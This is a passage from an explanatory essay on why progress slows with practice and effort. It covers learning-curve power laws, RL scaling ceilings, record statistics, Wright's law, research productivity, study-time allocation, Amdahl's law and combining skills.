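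In one experiment, networks trained on 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty generally learned the more frequent tasks earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). In another experiment, some tasks built on others. When the advanced tasks were only slightly more common than the basic ones, networks learned the basic ones first. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that skipped the basic ones.

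Minniti and colleagues also varied the length of the tail and compared the resulting scaling laws with the theory. The exponents for network size were within 6% of the predictions, while those for the amount of data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve was fitted. This is the best support so far for a causal link between the tail and the curve, because the researchers set the frequencies. However, they did not test large language models or natural text, and they say it is unclear whether complex skills are learned in such discrete steps.

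There is also evidence that power-law scaling does not require a long tail. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that Barkeshli and colleagues found it in networks trained on random walks between the points of a graph, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build up useful internal features before they suddenly master a task, so a skill that seems to appear all at once may have been partly learned for some time.

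### Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

Improvement can follow a power law indefinitely only if new rare cases keep appearing. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about networks trained repeatedly on the same texts, since further passes add no new rare skills. Similarly, a taxi driver in a town with 40 streets runs out of new routes to learn.

Reinforcement learning often works with a fixed set of tasks. A language model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that earned a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models in repeated passes over a set of about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 to measure progress. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. They fitted the share of correct answers,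 R, with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, the model has made three-quarters of the gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times. Well past the midpoint, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as a power law, C^(−B). The curve is distinctive because its ceiling lies well below a perfect score.

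The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of the longest run, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The best training method had an estimated ceiling of 61% correct.

With the same problems, more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The levelling-off therefore does not show that the models had learned all they could from the problems. Some levelling-off is also inevitable because a share of correct answers cannot exceed 100%, and Khatri and colleagues chose their formula partly because it suits bounded scores. Measuring how much the fixed problem set contributes would require adding new problems while keeping the model and method constant.

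*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, under its fixed computing budgets, most training runs covered only the early part of the curve and stopped before performance leveled off. Models with lower loss before reinforcement learning performed better after it, with correlations between loss and performance of −0.93 to −0.99.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the levelling-off formula with one in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Forecasts stayed accurate in maths up to twice the computation used for the fit, but were less reliable in coding and planning. The second formula must eventually fail because it would predict scores above 100%, but a typical run ends too soon to show when.

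### Generalisation and rival explanations

Novikov's model treats every situation as separate, so mastering one never helps or interferes with mastering another. Most teaching, however, relies on what students learn in one situation helping them in others. A child who understands how to carry digits can add numbers they have never practiced. When a general rule covers many rare cases, a learner can master them without meeting each one, so those cases matter less than the formula suggests.

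Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 300 numbers to turn digits into words, such as 123 into "one hundred twenty three". It was least accurate on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, because the training set contained little evidence of how to handle them. In a further experiment, they gave a network extra guidance derived from a short program that carries out the task step by step, and its accuracy on these numbers rose from 62% to 89%.

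Averaging across people, or across the parts of one person's skill, can also produce the same curve. In Novikov's own model, even equally common situations can produce a power law if the learner becomes less likely to learn from each encounter as they improve. This counts against Novikov's emphasis on the environment, because the power law here comes entirely from the learner.

Researchers can learn more about why progress slows by changing the situations a learner encounters than by fitting another learning curve. If rare situations cause the slowdown, learning should speed up when a teacher stages them more often, and the remaining mistakes should mostly involve situations the learner has seldom seen. Rarity would not explain why a taxi driver still takes wrong turns on the common route to the station after ten years.

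## Why better methods become harder to find

A baker who shapes the same loaf hundreds of times a day meets no rare cases, yet the baker's speed also rises quickly at first and slowly later. One explanation is that practice works as a search for faster methods. The baker tries small changes, such as folding the dough from the other side, and keeps the ones that save time. Each change the baker keeps makes the method faster, so the next change has to improve on a faster method.

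### Counting records

Suppose that every new method a learner tries is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of times, and that the learner keeps the fastest so far. An attempt is a *record* if it beats all earlier ones. Among the first n attempts, the fastest is equally likely to be the first, the second or any other, so the chance that it is the latest is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n attempts:

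1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The average number of records is about 2.9 after 10 attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so the last 900 attempts produce fewer records than the first 10.

These numbers are the same for every distribution, as long as there are no ties, but the size of the gains depends on the distribution. In the table, each method takes between 20 and 40 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely.

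| Attempts | Chance that the latest is a record | Expected records so far | Expected best time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.5 | 20.02 |

Long runs of failure are normal in such a search. After n attempts, there is an even chance that none of the next n will beat the best so far, because the best of all 2n attempts is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. Someone who tries 100 methods and then finds no improvement in the next 100 has had ordinary luck, but may conclude that nothing better exists and stop searching too early.

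Some distributions have a long upper tail, so that rare successes are enormous and each record tends to be a bigger step than the last. Even then, the expected gain from each further attempt shrinks. If higher scores are better and F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores x or less, the expected gain from attempt n is

∫ F(x)^(n−1) · (1 − F(x)) dx

Attempt n lifts the best score past some level x only if it exceeds x and all n − 1 earlier attempts fell short of x. The chance that all earlier attempts fell short drops with every attempt, at every level, so the expected improvement shrinks. This holds for any fixed distribution of scores with a finite average.

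Remembering failures doesn't change the odds much. If a cook works through a list of 50 recipes in random order, never repeating one, the nth recipe still has a 1/n chance of being a new favourite, until the list runs out.

### Crossman's cigar makers

The psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman proposed in 1959 that people speed up through this kind of chance search. According to *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019), his best-known data came from ten women with different amounts of experience who operated cigar-making machines in one factory. The more cigars a worker had made, the less time she took to make each one, and times were still falling very slightly among those who had made more than ten million.

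Comparing workers with different amounts of experience can mislead. If slow workers tended to leave the factory, the most experienced ones would be faster even if nobody improved after the first year. However, Crossman found similar curves in other people's data on card sorting, adding digits, learning mazes and operating a lathe.

In Crossman's theory, learners use their faster methods more often as they practise, and become less likely to find a still faster one. The shift towards faster methods slows down even if the chance of finding new ones doesn't fall. Suppose a worker has four ways of doing a step, which take 10, 8, 6 and 4 seconds, and uses them equally often, for an average of 7 seconds. After each round of practice, the worker raises each method's share by 10% for every second it is faster than the average, and cuts it by 10% for every second it is slower. The first round reduces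 the average to 6.5 seconds. Once the worker uses the 4-second method 90% of the time and the 6-second method for the rest, another round saves less than 0.04 seconds.

Under this rule, the gain from each round is proportional to the variance of the times, a measure of their spread. Selection reduces this variance, so later rounds bring smaller gains. The theory of natural selection contains a similar result, and Crossman cited the geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 book on the subject.

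Crossman thought his theory explained the power law of practice. Rosenbaum and Janczyk asked whether the later evidence for exponential curves counted against it. They simulated 2,000 searches of 2,000 trials each, in which a program drew random settings for a formula and kept any that fitted better than its best so far. They counted how many searches improved at each trial. A power function and an exponential both accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these counts, so they concluded that an exponential fit does not refute Crossman.

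The simulation supports a weaker conclusion. If the draws were independent, the expected number of improvements at trial n is 2,000/n, which is exactly a power function. An exponential still fit the results extremely well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a curve has the right form. The simulation also counted how often improvements occurred, whereas learning curves plot how long a task takes.

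### Racing memories

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) used the same statistics to explain how people come to do things automatically. Children first add small numbers by counting, which is slow but reliable. Each time they meet 4 + 3, they store a separate memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, the child starts counting and retrieving all of these memories at the same time, and answers with whichever finishes first.

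If N memories have the same distribution of retrieval times, the time until the first one comes to mind is the smallest of N draws from that distribution. A child with 20 memories of 4 + 3 usually answers faster than one with two, because at least one of the 20 is likely to come to mind quickly. But the sooner the fastest memory comes to mind, the less likely another is to come sooner. If retrieval times are exponentially distributed, doubling the number of memories halves the average time to retrieve the first one. Logan proved that this average falls as a power function of N for a broad class of distributions.

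Crossman's worker replaces a slow method with a faster one and keeps it, but Logan's child repeats the race between counting and remembered answers on every problem. An answer can therefore take longer today than it did yesterday, even though the average time falls with practice. The child doesn't count any faster, and no single memory becomes faster to recall.

Logan also simulated races between memory and a starting method over 1 to 32 encounters with a problem, varying the starting method's speed. On average, the starting method finished first in only 21% of races after 16 encounters and 16% after 32. Simulated learners whose starting methods differed by about 100 milliseconds were only 15 milliseconds apart after 32 encounters, so the quality of the first method soon mattered little. A power function still fitted the simulated times closely, although the race changed its exponent.

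A distinctive prediction is that, as people practise, the standard deviation of their times (a measure of how much they vary) should fall as a power function with the same exponent as the average. This is a stricter test than the power law for averages alone.

The theory has failed some tests. In two experiments with invented arithmetic problems, Rickard found that people were answering entirely from memory by about the sixtieth time they saw each problem. Neither the average times nor their standard deviations followed a power law over the whole of practice, but the law did hold within each strategy. Rickard proposed instead that each strategy has its own power law. The analysis by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort also conflicts with the theory, which derives a power law for each person, because they found that most individuals' times followed exponentials.

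### Factories and the parts of a design

Organisations search for better methods too. Wright's observation about aircraft in 1936 became known as *Wright's law*:

c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

Here c is the cost of a unit, y is the number made so far and α is the rate of improvement. The *progress ratio*, 2^(−α), is the factor by which cost changes when total output doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. At that ratio, halving the cost takes a little over three doublings, or about nine times the output.

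The law does not establish that production causes the savings. If a factory's total output doubles every year and costs fall by 20% with each doubling, costs also fall by 20% each year. Cheaper materials or outside inventions could produce the same graph. Some researchers have argued that time predicts the cost of several technologies at least as well as output does.

According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), the economist John Muth argued in 1986 that workers on the shop floor reduce costs by searching at random for new techniques. If each new technique is equally likely to cost any amount between 0 and 1, the expected best cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). A successful attempt halves the cost on average, but the chance of success equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.01, one in a hundred. Muth's model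 produces Wright's law if workers make attempts in proportion to the number of units they produce.

Costs fall far too fast in this version, which has a progress ratio of 50%. McNerney and colleagues obtained slower improvement by assuming that the parts of a design depend on one another. For example, a factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt might also have to change the loading bay. In their model, each attempt changes a randomly chosen part, and new costs are drawn at random for that part and every part it affects. The factory keeps the new costs only if their total is lower.

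Improvements become rarer as costs fall, especially when a change affects several parts at once. Suppose each attempt draws a part's new cost at random, evenly between 0 and 1, and every part now costs 0.1. A part that affects no others improves in 10% of attempts. If a change redraws the costs of two parts together, their total falls in only 2% of attempts, and with three parts it falls in 0.45%. Once each part's cost has halved to 0.05, these chances drop to 5%, 0.5% and about 0.06%, which are a half, a quarter and an eighth of their earlier values.

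The rate of improvement in the long run is

α = 1/(γ·d\*)

γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. For small c, the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. Evenly spread costs give γ = 1, and a larger γ makes very cheap versions rarer. The *design complexity*, d\*, is the number of parts that have to change together. The table shows what the product γd\* implies.

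| γ·d\* | Progress ratio | Factor by which attempts must grow to halve cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 4 |
| 3 | 79% | 8 |
| 4 | 84% | 16 |

A product of 3 gives roughly the progress ratio that factories often report. The formula doesn't include the total number of parts, so a machine with 1,000 parts that change in pairs will eventually improve faster than one with 20 parts that change four at a time.

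In most designs, some parts affect more parts than others do. A part can get cheaper when someone redesigns it or another part that affects it. For each part, McNerney and colleagues find the redesign that affects the fewest parts and count them. The largest of these counts is d\*, and the part with that count eventually makes up most of the cost. If most parts can improve in pairs but one can improve only together with three others, d\* is 4.

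The part that is slowest to improve also makes progress uneven. Costs barely move for long periods, then drop sharply when an attempt to improve it succeeds. When several equally slow parts make up the cost, their drops average out and the decline looks smooth.

A manager would struggle to use the formula to forecast costs. McNerney and colleagues note that d\* can differ for the same product depending on whether an engineer lists whole systems, such as the electrical system, or individual components. The other term, γ, describes designs that nobody has tried yet. The formula's agreement with a typical progress ratio is encouraging, but many combinations of γ and d\* would produce the same ratio.

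### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have looked for the same slowdown in research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines how much research it takes to keep technologies improving at a steady percentage rate. It defines *research productivity* as the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers, which is usually estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

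Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 version of their paper put the fall in research productivity for chips at 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. They found a fall of about 5% a year for crop yields. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied.

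New fields might make up for exhausted old ones, as the transistor did for the vacuum tube, so Bloom and colleagues also studied the whole US economy. They measured output as growth in *total factor productivity*, the economic growth left over after accounting for increases in labour and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the early 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since the growth rate dropped by a factor of only about 1.8. The science and economics blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found similar results.

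A record search would produce this pattern. If attempts double every decade, the latest decade always contains about half of all attempts ever made, so it has about an even chance of containing the best one. Records then arrive at a steady rate, but only because the number of attempts keeps growing. If each record also improves the technology by the same percentage on average, steady growth requires exponentially rising effort. Other causes could produce the same pattern, such as laboratories duplicating one another's work or a growing field recruiting less able researchers.

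In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, since chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster by 2014.

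Both figures describe the same chips, just as a learner's progress can look different in minutes per task and tasks per hour. Percentages suit a question about economic growth, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But Guzey and colleagues point out that the paper measures crop yields, which rose by roughly constant amounts, in percentages and medical progress in years of life saved. Choosing a scale on which progress looks steady makes the estimated productivity depend almost entirely on the number of researchers. Guzey and colleagues also reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues themselves ask how much of its growth comes from innovation and how much from moving resources between firms.

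Counting patents avoids the choice between percentages and amounts. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-year record of patenting by all US firms. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average. The elasticity of patents to research, the percentage change in patents that comes with a 1% change in research inputs, was flat or rising. Firms that increased their patenting also grew more productive, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth not accounted for by patents declined.

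If patents are a good count of ideas, Bloom and colleagues have misidentified the problem. *Asterisk* magazine's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. But patents differ greatly in value, and firms may patent smaller inventions than they used to. An earlier version of the study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), partly addresses these concerns by finding little evidence of a general long-term decline in high-quality patenting.

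An invention has to be new to earn a patent, but it doesn't have to beat the best existing method. A chemist can patent a tenth way of making a drug even if it costs more than the first nine. Patents per researcher could therefore rise while improvements on the best method became rarer. The patent evidence weakens the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but it doesn't show whether each further improvement in a given technology takes more work.

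### When the distribution improves

The 1/n rule applies to a learner who draws every attempt from the same distribution. Real learners often start from what they already know. Suppose a baker tries only small variations on the current method, and each takes between 10% less time and 30% more, with every value in that range equally likely. A quarter of the variations are then improvements, however fast the baker becomes, so the chance of success at the hundredth attempt is still 25%, compared with 1% under the 1/n rule. The baker's time falls by an average of 1.25% per attempt, and this percentage gain does not diminish.

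This assumption is as strong as that of a fixed distribution. It implies that a good method has as many similar methods that improve on it as a bad one does, which cannot remain true near a physical limit, such as the minimum time a baker's hands must spend on the dough.

If 100 bakers have each tried ten methods independently, a baker who copies the best method in the group gets the benefit of 1,000 attempts at once. The baker's next independent attempt then has less than a 0.1% chance of beating that method, compared with a 9% chance of beating the best of the baker's own ten. Copying therefore brings a large gain followed by a sharper slowdown, unless the others keep searching and sharing what they find.

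New tools can restart a search that has stalled. If an engineer has built and tested 100 designs, the next has about a 1% chance of beating the best so far. Suppose the engineer then gets software that can reliably compare 100 new designs at a time before any are built, and builds only the best of each batch. The first design built this way has an even chance of setting a record, because it is the best of 100 new designs and the current record is the best of 100 earlier ones. The chance falls to 1 in 12 for the eleventh and is back to 1% by the ninety-ninth.

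One new tool therefore delays the slowdown, but continued improvements to the tools can prevent it. If the number of designs the software can compare grows by 10% with every build, the chance of a record eventually settles at about 9%, and if that number doubles each time, the chance settles at 50%. If the tools improve at an accelerating rate, the search can even become more successful over time.

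Technologies also supply parts for later ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved towards set goals. The complex circuits could not appear until circuits of intermediate complexity had evolved. Such a discovery raises the standard that later designs must meet, but it also makes some of those designs possible. The paper criticizes Muth's model and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, which can change which designs are available to engineers.

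*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, an essay on the history of progress, accepts that steady exponential growth requires exponentially rising inputs, but argues that people also get better at finding ideas. On this view, the long-run acceleration of growth suggests that people's ability to find ideas has usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. However, the number of people searching also grew, which weakens this history as evidence that people got better at searching.

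## Improving several skills at once

A learner whose progress on one skill has slowed can switch to another. A pianist who would gain little from another month of scales may gain a lot from a month of sight-reading. Switching can keep progress fast, but for how long depends on how the skills combine.

### Where the next hour helps most

In the simplest case, the total value of several skills is the sum of their separate values. Suppose h hours of practice on a skill yield ln(1 + h) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. Thirty hours on one skill yield 3.4 points, while ten hours on each of three skills yield 7.2 in total. After thirty hours on one skill, another hour would add only 0.03 points, while the first hour on a new skill would add 0.69.

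Gains still slow when practice is spread across three skills. Doubling practice to 20 hours per skill raises the total gain to 9.1 points, so the second 30 hours add only 1.9.

To get the most points, the learner should spend each hour on the skill with the highest marginal gain. Practice lowers that gain until another skill offers as much, so a learner who follows this rule ends up with equal marginal gains across the skills practiced, though not necessarily equal hours. If three skills yield 3, 2 and 1 times ln(1 + h) points after h hours, the best way to divide 30 hours is 15.5, 10 and 4.5. The marginal gain is then 0.18 points per hour for each skill. With less than three hours in total, the learner should skip the third skill.

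A learner who has divided their time well has already used up the easy gains in every skill, so moving hours between skills won't speed up their progress. If they improve much faster after moving time from one skill to another, they had probably divided it poorly before.

The rule can fail when progress in a skill is slow at first. *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning* (Son and Sethi, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how a learner should divide time under different learning curves. If each further hour always adds less than the one before, the items the learner knows least should get the most time. If the curves are S-shaped, the best division depends on how much time is available, in ways that can be hard to guess.

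Suppose a skill yields 1/(1 + e^(5−h)) points after h hours, so that it improves fastest around the fifth hour. A learner with six hours for two such skills gets 0.74 points by spending them all on one, but only 0.24 by spending three on each. With 12 hours, an equal split yields 1.46 points and a single skill only 1.01. With 10 hours, every split yields 1 point. In the six-hour case, the equal split is the worst choice, even though the marginal gains from the two skills are equal.

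### How people divide their study time

Psychologists have studied this choice mostly with vocabulary. *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?* (Metcalfe, 2002) describes a review of 19 earlier studies covering 46 combinations of materials and participants. In 35 of those combinations, people spent more time on harder items. The usual explanation was that people study whatever is furthest from the level they want to reach, and stop once they reach it.

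However, nearly all of these studies presented one item at a time and set no time limit. An extra minute on a hard word did not take a minute away from an easy one, so people had no reason to compare marginal gains.

Metcalfe had twelve students at Columbia University choose which Spanish translations to study. The students saw English words in groups of three, one easy, one of medium difficulty and one difficult, and clicked on a word to see its translation. They had five seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute for each group. They spent more time on the easy words than on the difficult ones when they had five seconds, and more on the difficult ones when they had up to a minute. Overall, they spent the most time on the medium words.

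Students who knew Spanish well spent more of their time on the difficult words, as the rule would suggest for people who had already learned the easy ones. But of the 17 students who had claimed to be experts, eight remembered about as little as the novices, and they still divided their time as the real experts did. People seem to divide their time according to the gains they expect, and those expectations may be wrong.

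These results don't show whether the students chose well. *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time to a Region of Proximal Learning* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) tested this by having a computer set the study times for 12 other students. The computer showed words at one level of difficulty for ten seconds each and all other words for one second each. Students recalled 32% of the words when the medium ones got the extra time, 27% when the easy ones did and 25% when the difficult ones did. Only the difference between 32% and 25% was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence against concentrating on difficult words than against concentrating on easy ones.

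When students controlled their own study time, spending longer on difficult words did little to improve recall. Students spent an average of 0.7 seconds on each difficult word when they had five seconds per group, and 8.6 seconds when they had up to a minute. Recall of these words rose from 1% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two earlier researchers had called this pattern "labor in vain".

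The best use of a student's next second of study depends on how much recall that second adds, which can differ from the average recall per second. The easy words had the highest average, but a student who relied on it would have studied them too long. Metcalfe and Kornell measured the added recall with two more groups, of 33 and 29 students, who saw words for between half a second and eight seconds. Recall rose more for the easy words in the first half-second. After that, it rose faster for the medium words, though not every difference was statistically significant.

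Leaving an item too early can also waste time. In two further experiments, with 24 students each, every word pair appeared twice, either back to back or with other words in between. When each showing lasted eight seconds, students remembered more if the showings were spaced apart, which is the usual finding. When each lasted half a second, they remembered more if the showings were back to back. Metcalfe and Kornell concluded that an interruption hurts when learning is still fast. They tested the students soon after each block, so these experiments don't show which schedule is better for remembering words a month later.

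People may also be worse than a well-designed program at choosing what to study. In a 1972 experiment that Metcalfe and Kornell discuss, Richard Atkinson taught German vocabulary. People who chose their own words did 53% better than people whose words a computer picked at random. When the computer favoured words that a person had partly learned, the improvement over random selection was 108%. But Atkinson had told the people who chose for themselves to study words they did not know. They may have thought this meant spending as much time on words they had little hope of learning as on words they had nearly learned.

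Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people notice how fast they are learning and move on when the rate feels close to zero. They compared this to animals leaving a feeding place when food becomes scarce. In their model, people move on sooner when time is short or when there are many easy alternatives. This behavior approximates the rule of equal marginal gains without requiring anyone to calculate the gains.

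A low rate of learning for a word, however, can mean that the student has already learned it, can't take in any more of it for now, or finds it too hard. It makes sense to come back to the word later if the student can't take in more for now, but not if they have already learned it.

### Bottlenecks

In many tasks, the parts depend on one another, so the gain from improving one part depends on the state of the rest. On a vocabulary test, by contrast, a student who forgets one word still gets credit for the others.

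Suppose a task takes 60 minutes and has three steps, of 30, 20 and 10 minutes, done one after another. If a worker becomes ten times as fast at the longest step, that step takes three minutes and the whole task takes 33, so the worker is less than twice as fast overall. Reducing that step to no time would save only three more minutes. The 20-minute step is now the longest, and doubling the worker's speed there would save ten.

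This is an instance of *Amdahl's law*, which computer scientists use to work out how much a partial improvement speeds up a whole program. If a part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 10, so the factor is 1.82. The factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 here, however large s becomes.

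The law takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) that adding processors would help less than many people hoped. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds. This limited the speed-up to between five and seven times, however many processors a computer had.

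A worker can avoid the limit for a while by changing which step they practise. In the table, each week of practice halves the time for one step. One worker always practises the step that took 30 minutes at the start, and the other practises whichever step currently takes longest.

| Week | Always the same step (minutes for the task) | The longest step each week (minutes for the task) |
|---|---|---|
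| Start | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 30.9 | 17.5 |

After five weeks, the worker who switches is far ahead, although both have practised equally hard and halved a step every week. That worker's weekly savings still shrink, from 15 minutes to 5. A worker who began with the ten-minute step would save five minutes in the first week and could then save 15 in the second by switching to a longer step. Returns can therefore rise simply because someone started with a step that offered smaller savings.

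The limit is stricter if the steps happen at the same time. If three cooks prepare parts of a meal side by side, taking 30, 20 and 10 minutes, the meal is ready after 30 minutes. Making the slowest cook ten times as fast only reduces this to 20 minutes, because the second cook still needs that long. Until the slowest cook improves, speeding up the other two saves no time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. People often respond to a faster step by doing more of it, as computer users do when they run larger simulations on faster machines. The worker in the example could keep spending 30 minutes on the first step and do ten times as much of it within the same hour. This helps only if someone needs the extra work. An analyst who can draw charts ten times as fast can put 50 in a report instead of five, but readers may not want more than five.

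### Skills that multiply one another

Bottlenecks also affect quality. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks damages the whole product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, output rises steeply with skill, and workers who make few mistakes end up working together.

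Suppose a job has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten go right. The table shows what happens if a worker repeatedly halves the chance of error at every step.

| Chance of error at each step | Chance that the whole job succeeds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | – |
| 10% | 35% | 24 |
| 5% | 60% | 25 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 18 |
| 1.25% | 88% | 11 |

The gains do not shrink at first, although each halving of errors removes fewer than the one before. They shrink later because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

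Improving a skill also helps more when the other skills are good. In a ten-step task, raising one step from 90% to 99% reliability adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nine steps are 90% reliable, and 8.2 points if they are 99% reliable. Better diagnosis therefore helps a surgeon with excellent technique more than a careless one, who would spoil many of the additional operations that were the right choice.

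Improving several skills at once doesn't guarantee increasing returns. Suppose the level of each skill grows with the square root of practice, so that doubling the practice raises it by 41%. If the result is the product of two such skills, doubling the practice on both doubles the result, so returns are constant. With three skills, the result grows 2.8-fold, so returns increase. The flatter the individual curves, the more skills are needed for returns to increase. If two skills follow the ln(1 + h) curve and the result is their product, the first hour on each adds 0.48 to the result, the second adds 0.73 and the third adds 0.71, so returns begin to diminish after the second hour.

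### When the last bit of effort pays most

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong. In *Increasing returns to effort are common*, Habryka (2025) accepts that most things have diminishing returns but argues that much of Lightcone's work does not.

Habryka's simplest case is a winner-take-all contest. If everyone else puts in 98% of the possible effort, someone who also stops at 98% may get nothing, while someone who goes on to 99% wins the prize. Software markets can work this way because users can switch to a better product almost immediately.

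Additional training can bring smaller and smaller improvements in performance but larger and larger gains in prize money, as when a tenth of a second decides an Olympic medal. But not every competitor can get those larger gains. If ten equally good sprinters all double their training, each still has a one in ten chance of winning.

A reader commenting on Habryka's essay describes a case in which the last step only looks larger. Some people who reach a test's maximum score could have scored higher if the test allowed it, so moving from 99% to 100% can raise an observer's estimate of someone's ability more than moving from 98% to 99% did.

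Habryka's second argument concerns coordination. If everyone on a team has to keep up with everyone else, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that keeping up with each colleague. A team of 20 has 610 hours left for its actual work, and a team of 40 has 820. Beyond 41 people, each new member reduces the total. A team of 80 has 40 hours left, the same as one person working alone.

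Longer hours or greater skill can therefore help both by getting more done and by keeping the team small. On the same assumptions, a project that needs 600 productive hours a week takes 20 people working 40 hours each, or 14 people working 50. Each person on the smaller team works 25% longer but does about 43% more of the project, because they have fewer colleagues to keep up with.

The calculation assumes that the fiftieth hour of a week is as productive as the tenth, but people may get less done when they are tired. Organisations also divide people into departments so that they don't all have to keep up with one another. Habryka acknowledges this, and warns readers that a boss has an obvious interest in telling employees to work harder. He also thinks that choosing the right project matters more than effort on any one project, and supports employees who spend two or three weeks a year trying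 out work elsewhere.

### Rare combinations

Someone who can't become the best at one skill may still become the best at a combination. *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and macroeconomic modelling. Becoming one of the top experts in either field is hard, but it is easier to become good enough at the two that nobody else is better at both. Such a person is on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that nobody else is at least as good in every skill and better in at least one.

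Diminishing returns make it easier to become the best at a combination of skills. A statistician might go from knowing nothing about the study of ageing to being competent in it in the hours it would take to move from the top 2% of statisticians to the top 1%. There are also far more combinations to be best at than single specialties, since a hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

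But Wentworth adds two conditions for being on the frontier to be worth much. First, there has to be some distance between the person and others with similar skills. If one person is slightly better at statistics and another is slightly better on ageing, they leave little work for someone between them. Second, the combination of skills has to be useful for problems that people care about. Many people could become the world's best table-tennis player among sprinters, but few problems require that combination.

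Combining merely good skills makes a person rare more slowly than it might seem. If 16 skills are unrelated, about one person in 4 billion is in the top quarter at all of them. But few problems need 16 skills at that modest level, and if people often learn the skills together, more people have all of them than this calculation predicts.

A comment on *Six Specializations Makes You World-Class* objects that even 100,000 career paths would leave about 80,000 competitors on each. Another worry in the same discussion is that others have already taken the good skill combinations. A valuable combination may also stop being rare once people notice it. For example, if statistics proves useful for research on ageing, universities will start teaching it to everyone in the field.

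*The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom*, a reply to Wentworth, applies the same idea to promising projects that fail because nobody involved has the right combination of seemingly basic skills. A community can have brilliant neuroscientists and programmers and still lack someone who can also keep accounts and answer email.

A combination of skills matters most when one person needs all of them. A programmer and a writer can produce a website by dividing the work, so neither needs the other's skill. A textbook on programming is harder to divide, because the writer has to know which explanations will confuse a beginner. If a job is small enough for one person, someone with both skills also has an advantage over two specialists, because they avoid the coordination problems that Habryka describes.

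### When to add a new skill

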